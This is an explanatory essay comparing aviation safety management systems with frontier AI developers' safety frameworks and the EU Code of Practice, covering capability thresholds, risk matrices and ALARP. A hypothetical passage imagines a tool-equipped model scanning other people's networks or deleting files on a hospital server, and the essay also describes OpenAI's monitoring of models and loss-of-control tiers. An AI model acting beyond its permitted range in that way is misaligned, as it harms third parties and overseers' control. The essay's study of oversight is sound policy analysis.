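# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice compared with aviation safety management systems

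## What is a safety management system, and which AI documents resemble one?

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's documented process for finding the hazards in its own work, deciding which risks to accept, checking whether its precautions work and answering to an authority for the result. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency through which 193 states agree common rules for flying, requires one for international airlines, the maintenance companies that serve them, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports. AI developers have no such tradition, but since 2023 several companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models have published policies with a similar purpose, usually called safety frameworks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety and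 security chapter ("the Code" for short) asks companies that sign it to adopt such a framework and keep to it.

### Why aviation added management systems to its rules

For most of the twentieth century, people made flying safer by fixing what had failed. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) divides this history into overlapping periods. In the earliest, which ran to the late 1960s, investigators looked mainly for technical failures and engineers fixed them, while regulators added more inspection and enforcement. By the early 1970s accidents had become much rarer, and attention turned to pilots and mechanics. Investigators still tended to attribute a pilot's mistake to the pilot alone, with little regard for the employer who had set the roster, bought the equipment and written the procedure.

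That changed in the 1990s with the idea of the "organisational accident". The psychologist James Reason pictured an airline's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in the slices line up. The last hole is often an error by a front-line worker, but the others, such as a purchasing decision or conflicting company goals, may have been there for years. ICAO uses Reason's term for these, latent conditions, and points out that the people who create them usually mean well. Rules about aircraft or pilots have trouble addressing latent conditions because they come from management decisions that may be lawful.

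Scott Snook, who studied organisational failure, called a related difficulty practical drift. Designers write procedures for ideal conditions, but staff have to follow them when a tool is missing, an aircraft is late or a system doesn't behave as the manual describes. They find workarounds, which usually succeed, so nobody reports them. Some of these bypass a protection whose purpose people have forgotten. An inspector who visits twice a year is unlikely to see this, but the company can see it every day if it has some way of monitoring daily work.

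The safety management system (SMS) was added to older, prescriptive rules, including those on aircraft certification. ICAO treats compliance with those rules as the foundation of an SMS. It also warns states against requiring an SMS everywhere, because one may bring little extra safety where existing rules already deal with an activity's hazards.

ICAO gathered its requirements into a single text, Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, in 2013. The annex binds states and applies to companies through national law. A state that departs from one of its standards must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) made the latest changes applicable from 26 November 2026 and extended the SMS requirement to certified heliports and to certificated operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. As in earlier versions, nothing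 in the annex moves responsibility for safety from the company to the state.

### Four components and twelve elements

Annex 19 defines a safety management system (SMS) as "a systematic approach to managing safety", including an organisation's structures, accountabilities, policies and procedures. ICAO divides an SMS into four components and twelve elements, which it calls the minimum. It stresses in its guidance that all twelve elements apply to every provider. A regional operator with four aircraft will still implement them very differently from a global airline.

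| Component | Element | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety policy, objectives and resources | 1.1 Management commitment | Adopt a signed safety policy, promise the resources for it and set safety objectives |
| | 1.2 Safety accountability and responsibilities | Name one accountable executive and state which managers may decide that a risk is tolerable |
| | 1.3 Appointment of key safety personnel | Appoint a safety manager to run the system |
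| | 1.4 Coordination of emergency response planning | Fit any required emergency plan to the plans of the organisations it works with |
| | 1.5 SMS documentation | Keep an SMS manual and records of the system at work |
| 2. Safety risk management | 2.1 Hazard identification | Look for hazards both after events and before them, including where its work meets other organisations' |
| | 2.2 Safety risk assessment and mitigation | Analyse, assess and control the risk from each hazard |
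| 3. Safety assurance | 3.1 Safety performance measurement and monitoring | Measure progress towards the objectives and test whether controls work |
| | 3.2 The management of change | Spot changes that may alter the risk, and manage what they bring |
| | 3.3 Continual improvement of the SMS | Assess the system's own processes and improve them |
| 4. Safety promotion | 4.1 Training and education | Train staff until they are competent in their SMS duties |
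| | 4.2 Safety communication | Pass on safety-critical information and explain the reasons for procedures |

A made-up but ordinary example shows how the parts connect. Before take-off, pilots enter the aircraft's weight into a tablet computer, which calculates the speeds for lifting the nose and climbing away. A first officer types 62 tonnes instead of 72. The captain notices, they correct the figure, and the flight leaves on time. Because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, an airline that learned only from accidents would never hear of the mistake.

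Whether this airline hears of it depends first on its safety policy, which must include a reporting procedure and state when disciplinary action will not follow. The first officer knows the procedure and those conditions, and files a report that night.

Risk management starts when the safety office reads the report. A report is a reactive source, so the office also searches recorded flight data, a proactive source, for take-offs at speeds that did not match the weight. It finds eleven in six months, nine of them from the same two airports. At those airports, the ground-handling contractor tends to send the final weight a few minutes before departure, and crews enter it in a hurry. The late figure is therefore more of a hazard than the typing. Annex 19 does not require ground handlers to have an SMS, though a state may. Where a contractor has none, ICAO expects the airline's SMS to cover the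 hazards the contractor introduces. The office estimates the risk, which ICAO defines as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. A take-off at far too low a speed can destroy an aircraft, so even a small probability matters. The airline agrees with the contractor on a cut-off time for weight changes and has both pilots calculate the speeds separately. A manager with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk.

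For assurance, the airline tracks mismatches per thousand departures to see whether these measures made a difference. If the rate does not fall, the second pilot may have begun copying the first pilot's answer to save time, which would be a small example of practical drift. When the airline buys new tablets with a different entry screen a year later, it has to put that change through the same process before crews use them. For promotion, which runs alongside assurance, crews practise the double calculation in the simulator. The airline also sends them a short bulletin about the eleven take-offs, because people are more likely to keep doing a tedious check when they know what it is for.

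These simple steps form a system because each has an owner and leaves a record, and the result of one is used in the next. The aviation authority must find the SMS acceptable and then keep it under surveillance.

### Where the AI frameworks came from

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines frameworks as policies describing how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Most rest on an if-then commitment, under which the company must apply stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first such policy followed that September, when Anthropic, the developer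 of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Governments then took up the idea, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined afterwards. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR did not count IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, which had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

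All twelve texts describe safeguards on deployment, some arrangement for accountability and a way of revising the policy. Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt a model's development. These counts cover what companies wrote, which is weaker evidence than what they did, and the texts change quickly. METR made its comparison when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic moved to version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached 3.4 by November, the ninth version in a little over three years.

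The frameworks began as voluntary promises by companies, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, while European law works less directly.

### The AI Act, systemic risk and the Code

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. All providers of these models have some documentation and copyright duties. A smaller group has additional duties because its models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

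Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, can spread at scale through products built on them, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Since capability is hard to measure, Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic operations. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

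Under Annex 19, whether a firm needs an SMS depends on its activity, so a firm that flies paying passengers across a border needs one even if it has only two small helicopters. The AI Act's stricter rules apply according to how powerful a company's model is, so a company of any size can fall outside them by building a weaker one.

For models inside the boundary, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 does not mention a framework and leaves open how a company should organise itself to meet these duties. Codes of practice, which Article 56 provides for, supply that detail. OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the result as a co-regulatory instrument, in which the law sets the duties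 and companies choose whether to sign the text detailing how to meet them.

Independent experts, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the chairs, drafted the Code of Practice, and the European Commission and the AI Board of member states endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission tells providers that signing will bring them less paperwork and more legal certainty. In the statement of objectives in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, however, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory gets an agreed way of making its case, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can still find the case insufficient. Under Article 55, only a European harmonised standard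 would create a presumption that the provider complies.

Refusing to sign does not remove the duties either. Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, announced its decision in July 2025. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objecting to "legal uncertainties" and to measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still meet Article 55 for any model that carries systemic risk, but it can use other means if it shows that they are adequate. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter.

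Euronews (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters (safety, transparency and copyright), as well as xAI, which had not signed all three. These counts overstate the safety chapter's reach. The Commission describes it as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, and its commitments may never apply to many of the 21, including some small European firms. The signatories only partly overlap with the companies that had their own frameworks.

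| Companies | Among METR's twelve with a framework, December 2025 | Signed the Code, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Safety and security chapter only |
| G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA | Yes | No |
| IBM, Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | No | No |

The last row shows a significant gap in coverage, since the best open-weight models now come from China. The Act applies to their developers if they place such models on the European market, but these developers have made no commitment under the Code about how they will comply.

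What a signatory promises comes in ten commitments:

1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, follow it and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
3. Analyse each of those risks.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
5. Apply safety mitigations to the model.
6. Apply security mitigations, chiefly against theft of the model.
7. Justify the model to the AI Office in a Model Report.
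8. Allocate responsibility and resources for managing systemic risk, and promote a healthy risk culture.
9. Track, document and report serious incidents.
10. Keep further documentation and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

In the first of the ten commitments, Samwald and colleagues require the framework to describe, at a high level, how the company will carry out the whole chapter. It must set out and justify the criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. It must also state what mitigations each tier would call for, who inside the company is responsible, and how the company will revise the document. Finally, the company must estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has yet reached. This requirement has no obvious parallel in an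 SMS manual, since an airline rarely has to forecast when its aircraft will gain a new ability.

A developer's framework corresponds to the SMS manual, the document in which an airline describes its policy, processes and accountabilities. The Code corresponds to the appendix of Annex 19 that lists what every SMS must contain. In both fields, the document must also be put into practice. An airline with an excellent manual but no reports from its pilots does not have a working SMS, and the Code likewise separates creating a framework from implementing it.

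Some of the likeness is not accidental. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the eighth commitment, the European Commission notes that the commitment's measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. The second, third and fourth commitments closely resemble hazard identification and risk assessment. Other safety management elements are harder to match. None of the ten commitments has emergency planning or staff training in its title, and management of change, a separate element in Annex 19, would have to be found in the rules on updating the framework and reassessing models.

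The difference in legal force may matter as much as any missing element. An international airline must have an SMS that a state authority accepts. A developer can decline the Code, and one that signs writes its own framework and sends it to the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In November, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. How far a framework can stand in for an SMS therefore depends on which of the twelve elements a developer that keeps all ten commitments would have, which it would lack, and whether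 the AI Office's oversight is comparable to what an aviation authority does before and after it accepts an airline's system.

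## Does assessment start at a threshold or run all the time?

Almost anything can prompt an airline to assess a risk, including a pilot's report, an odd pattern in the flight data, or a plan to buy new tablets. A developer working under an if-then commitment does its most demanding safety work once a model gains a dangerous capability, and much less before then. The Code combines the two approaches. Its signatories promise to keep assessing a model throughout its life, and they judge the results against risk tiers, which work much like thresholds.

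### How an if-then commitment works

A company first names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as designing a pathogen, and works out how that harm would happen. It then sets a threshold at which the capability would make the harm significantly more likely, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it described beforehand, or stops if they aren't ready.

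OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows these steps closely. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not achievable with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, where it could create an unprecedented one. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create a known biological threat.

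OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets a score in advance for each test that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what it can do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

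Other companies are less specific about testing. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine state when or how often the company will test its models, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

### What three companies promise

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, with tools but without human help, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

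OpenAI loosened its policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with suitable safeguards. The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

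Sixteen months later, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued in more isolated computing environments, but many other Astra workloads stayed paused. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at Critical.

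Whether this was the promised halt is debatable, because it depends on whether the controls OpenAI introduced that summer amount to a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decides that. The company also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but as of 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one for cyberattacks is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means help beyond what attackers could get without generative AI. Applying this threshold requires someone to estimate how much harm would follow, whereas a tester can observe the model behavior that OpenAI's wording describes.

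When a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind will release it externally only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable. That body must see a safety case, an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. The company is less firm about protecting the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from theft. It recommends a security level but may decide that a lower one is adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models at that lower level.

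Google DeepMind has mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said the September 2025 version sharpened the definitions of critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and raised the recommended security for three kinds of misuse. The framework also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the update is an improvement overall, but the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

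Anthropic has moved furthest from the original idea. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

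Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard. If models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling that rate would mean the equivalent of roughly an 81-fold increase.

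Anthropic promises that once it reaches this threshold, it will pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development, systematically check its models' behaviour and publish a risk report with external review. It recommends that the industry do much more, including making a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its promise to delay development until it can make such an argument itself applies only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

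In return, the company now assesses its models on a schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If it finds such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the AI research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than a test of any one model (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The definition had also changed recently. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold, and the one for novel biological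 and chemical weapons, among the parts of the policy updated since the previous report.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The plan attached to the threshold contains no such pause. Anthropic did more than it had promised, but the public could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and predictability is one of the main reasons for having an if-then commitment.

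### What starts an assessment in aviation

An airline's SMS has no equivalent of a capability threshold. The mistyped take-off weight in the earlier example led to an assessment even though the aircraft had no new capability and nobody was hurt. A planned change, such as a new route or contractor, also prompts an assessment.

Aviation does use thresholds, but it applies them after the safety office has looked at a hazard. The likelihood and severity of the hazard's consequences then determine what the airline must do about it. In a pure if-then framework, the threshold comes earlier and determines whether anyone looks closely at all. Google DeepMind states that if its assessment shows a model has reached none of the levels, it treats the risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

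The two approaches also differ in who can start an assessment. In aviation, any pilot, mechanic or dispatcher can do so by filing a report. Under the AI frameworks, evaluation teams do most of this work, on occasions the company has chosen. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic can report suspected breaches of their company's policy, but a hazard the policy doesn't mention does not count as a breach.

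Developers do sometimes start a review in response to an event, as an airline would after a pilot's report. The summer's changes at OpenAI had two causes, the suspicion about Astra and what the company calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named after the platform where developers share AI models. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of work before deciding whether it could resume.

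### How the Code combines the two

Measure 1.2 of the Code, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, sets up two levels of assessment. The lighter one continues throughout the model's life, including its development. Signatories run quick tests at "trigger points" that they choose, and they must describe and justify the choice in their frameworks. The tests can be automatic and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users or a change in affordances, meaning what the tools and access around a model allow it to do. Signatories must also take account of serious incidents and of what they learn from monitoring the model after release. If the tests, incidents or monitoring give cause for concern, signatories widen the assessment or start a full one.

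In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market, though it may reuse earlier work that still applies.

Post-market monitoring, under Measure 3.5, is the closest equivalent to an airline's daily monitoring of its own operation. Signatories gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and checking malware collections and public forums for signs of misuse. None is compulsory, but a company that builds the model into its own products must monitor it there.

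Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model are exempt from the access requirement. An airline has to learn about its hazards mainly from its own staff and data, so outside testers with this kind of access add to the SMS cycle.

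Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report, in which it justifies releasing a model, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Further training, access to new tools, a different use or a serious incident could do this. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before the changed model reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months.

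According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of the framework it uses under the Code, OpenAI will not consider a six-month update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. When releases are frequent, a model that will soon be surpassed may never receive its six-month update, even though customers continue to use it.

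OpenAI's summary is also vague about when the company will run the lighter tests. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them at trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to think the risk has materially changed. Signatories of the Code promise to run such tests continuously, but none of OpenAI's examples requires a test after a fixed interval or amount of compute. The unredacted framework that goes to the AI Office may be more precise.

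The Code's cycle also starts behind a capability line of its own, the AI Act's test for systemic risk.

### One released model and one new tool

Suppose a developer releases a model in March. Before the release, testers asked it to break into a well-defended test network. It proposed plausible attacks but could not run programs, so it scored well below the company's cyber threshold. In September, the company lets the model run code and scan networks so that customers can check their own systems. Without any retraining, the model can now try an attack, see why it failed and try again, and it gets into networks it could not break into before.

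Under a pure if-then framework, the company tests only new models, so the next test comes with this model's successor, perhaps in January. Until then, customers have a model above the threshold with safeguards meant for one below it. But if somebody repeats the test in September, the framework works well, because the company knows which safeguards it must add and has little room to dispute them.

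The real frameworks would do better than this, to different degrees. OpenAI includes "significant new features" among the changes that can reopen its earlier findings. Google DeepMind normally checks for new capabilities at the end of a post-training run, which this change doesn't involve, although its testers try to allow for tools that others might add. Anthropic's policy calls for an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so analysis of a new tool for an old model might wait for the next Risk Report. The policy's table of thresholds also has no row for cyberattacks.

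Under the Code, a signatory that had named changes in affordances as a trigger point would run a quick test before the launch, while one that had chosen only dates and training compute might not. Measure 7.6 applies either way. Because the company is adding the tool deliberately, it would have to reassess the model and update its Model Report before customers could use the tool. But it would do so only if somebody recognised the change as material, and a product team that thinks of the tool as a convenience may never ask whether it is. Monitoring or an outside evaluator might then still find the problem, but only after the launch.

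If the developer had an SMS, the proposal to add a tool would start an assessment, whatever the model had scored in March. The safety office would ask the product team, support staff and some customers what could go wrong. They would probably mention hazards that no cyber threshold describes, such as the model scanning someone else's network or deleting files on a hospital's server during a test. The company might require proof of ownership before each scan, and afterwards count how often the model went outside the permitted range.

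The SMS has its own weakness, because no rule fixed in advance requires the company to stop. A manager with the right authority could accept the risk in September, with customers waiting, on the basis of a probability that is largely a guess. The developer has nothing comparable to an airline's records of thousands of similar flights, because nobody has used the tool before.

Other events after the release would separate the three approaches further.

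| Event | Pure if-then framework | The Code | SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company connects the model to its own tools | No new test | Monitoring may reveal it; the developer reassesses if it materially undermines the case for release | A hazard where two organisations' work meets, which the developer must look for |
| A user reports a near miss | No new test | Feeds into monitoring and can lead to a wider assessment | Starts hazard identification |
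| Six months pass without an event | No new test | Updated Model Report for the most capable models, with exceptions | Routine monitoring continues |

### Why keep thresholds at all?

Thresholds have an advantage when a company is under commercial pressure. The company sets them before a particular product depends on them, and outsiders can later compare what it did with what it said it would do. Because OpenAI had published its cyber threshold, anyone could ask in August 2026 whether it had really halted development. Outsiders can't do the same with an SMS, since normally only the airline and its authority know about a decision to accept a risk.

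Thresholds also save effort. Expert trials and strict security are expensive, and applying them to every small model would leave fewer resources for the dangerous ones. For example, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026, which checks a model's internal activity at every step and escalates suspicious cases, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

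The most important objection for the comparison with aviation is that some risks have no threshold. An airline can log a hazard before it knows how to measure it, but OpenAI's criteria deliberately exclude harms that build up slowly or resist measurement from its tracked categories. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from its framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. The Code has brought the subject back by requiring every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public summary for the Code sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI prefers to monitor after release. Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation but calls it exploratory.

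Risk can also rise between tests, as it did in the example. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the model. Safety margins and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds help if ability grows gradually, but they are less useful if a new tool takes a model from well below a capability threshold to well above it in a day.

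Thresholds are also less clear in practice than on paper. All three companies rely on judgment as well as scores, and they can change their definitions. Caution can also make a threshold harder to check. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, and Anthropic declared a threshold met because of models that did not yet exist. Both decisions were prudent, but even an outsider with every test result could not have predicted them.

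These are strong reasons against using a threshold to decide whether anyone looks for danger, but much weaker reasons against using one to decide when a company must stop. OpenAI now has nearly continuous monitoring, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. But in training and evaluations, it requires this monitoring only when a model uses tools and is at least as capable as Sol, one of its recent models, so the monitoring itself starts at a capability threshold.

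## How is it decided that a risk is acceptable?

Airlines can't remove every hazard, and AI developers can't prove that nobody will ever do harm with their models, so both have to decide when the remaining risk is small enough to go ahead. An airline's safety office usually estimates how likely and how severe an outcome is, then looks up the combination in a table. Signatories of the Code make a similar estimate, but their decision depends mainly on what the model can do.

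### The risk matrix

A safety office rates the consequences of a hazard, because the same condition can be harmless or dangerous. In ICAO's example, a fifteen-knot wind improves an aircraft's take-off when it blows straight down the runway but can push the aircraft off the side when it blows across. The office gives each consequence a likelihood from 1 to 5 and a severity from A to E, which together determine its cell in a matrix.

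| Likelihood | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4: Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
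| 1: Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Severity A covers destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths, B includes serious injuries and major equipment damage, and D is little more than a nuisance. If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it immediately or stop the activity. If it is tolerable, the activity may continue with suitable mitigations, though sometimes a manager must first accept the remaining risk. An acceptable risk needs no further work. The table never rates a catastrophic outcome as acceptable, however unlikely it is.

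ICAO offers the table as an example for each organisation to adapt. Its likelihood levels are based largely on past events: "remote" means that something has occurred rarely, and "improbable" that it is not known to have occurred. An airline with records of thousands of similar flights can apply these definitions fairly well, but they are a poor guide for a new kind of event. ICAO tells organisations to consider the quality of their data before deciding what is tolerable.

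ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide to using the matrix, rates one hazard before and after mitigation. An airline parked its aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic without knowing for how long, did not follow the manufacturer's instructions for long storage, and furloughed many of the staff who track maintenance. When it wants to fly again, some mandatory work is overdue and some parts are past their permitted life. Before mitigation, the guide rates the risk as occasional and hazardous (4B), which is intolerable.

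The airline then rehires staff and catches up on the maintenance. It starts with the aircraft it stored properly, makes a test flight before carrying passengers, and sends experienced pilots to airports where mechanics are available. ICAO concludes that these measures move the risk out of the intolerable region and perhaps into the acceptable one. If the measures make a dangerous malfunction improbable but no less severe, the new rating is 2B, which is tolerable. To be acceptable at that severity, the malfunction would have to be extremely improbable.

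Even this textbook case depends on judgment. ICAO describes the chance of malfunctions on the first flight as very high, yet rates it "occasional" where "frequent" might seem to fit better, and notes that no data support the calculation. The choice does not change the outcome here, because 5B is intolerable too. It would if the severity were major, since 5C is intolerable and 4C is tolerable.

### ALARP and the middle region

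Twelve of the matrix's 25 cells are tolerable. If a risk is still in one of them after mitigation, ICAO's guide advises companies to apply the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and use a cost-benefit analysis to help decide whether to do more. Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth.

The principle comes from British mining law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that it could not reasonably prop up every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" demanded less than "physically possible". An employer had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave the risk in place only if the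 sacrifice was grossly disproportionate. The employer had to prove that it was, and the Board had not. Parliament later used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The European Commission argued before the EU's Court of Justice that the phrase gave employers too much discretion, but lost in 2007.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, gave numerical limits for the tolerable region in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is normally intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, it proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE wrote these guidelines for workplaces and industrial sites, not for airlines.

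ALARP is stricter than the matrix in one respect. Even when a risk falls in a tolerable cell, the manager must show that no worthwhile precaution remains before accepting it.

### The Code's rule

Samwald and colleagues set out the Code's method in three measures. Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix with percentages and euros, or a single word such as "moderate". A matrix like ICAO's would satisfy the measure, but the Code does not mark any cells as intolerable.

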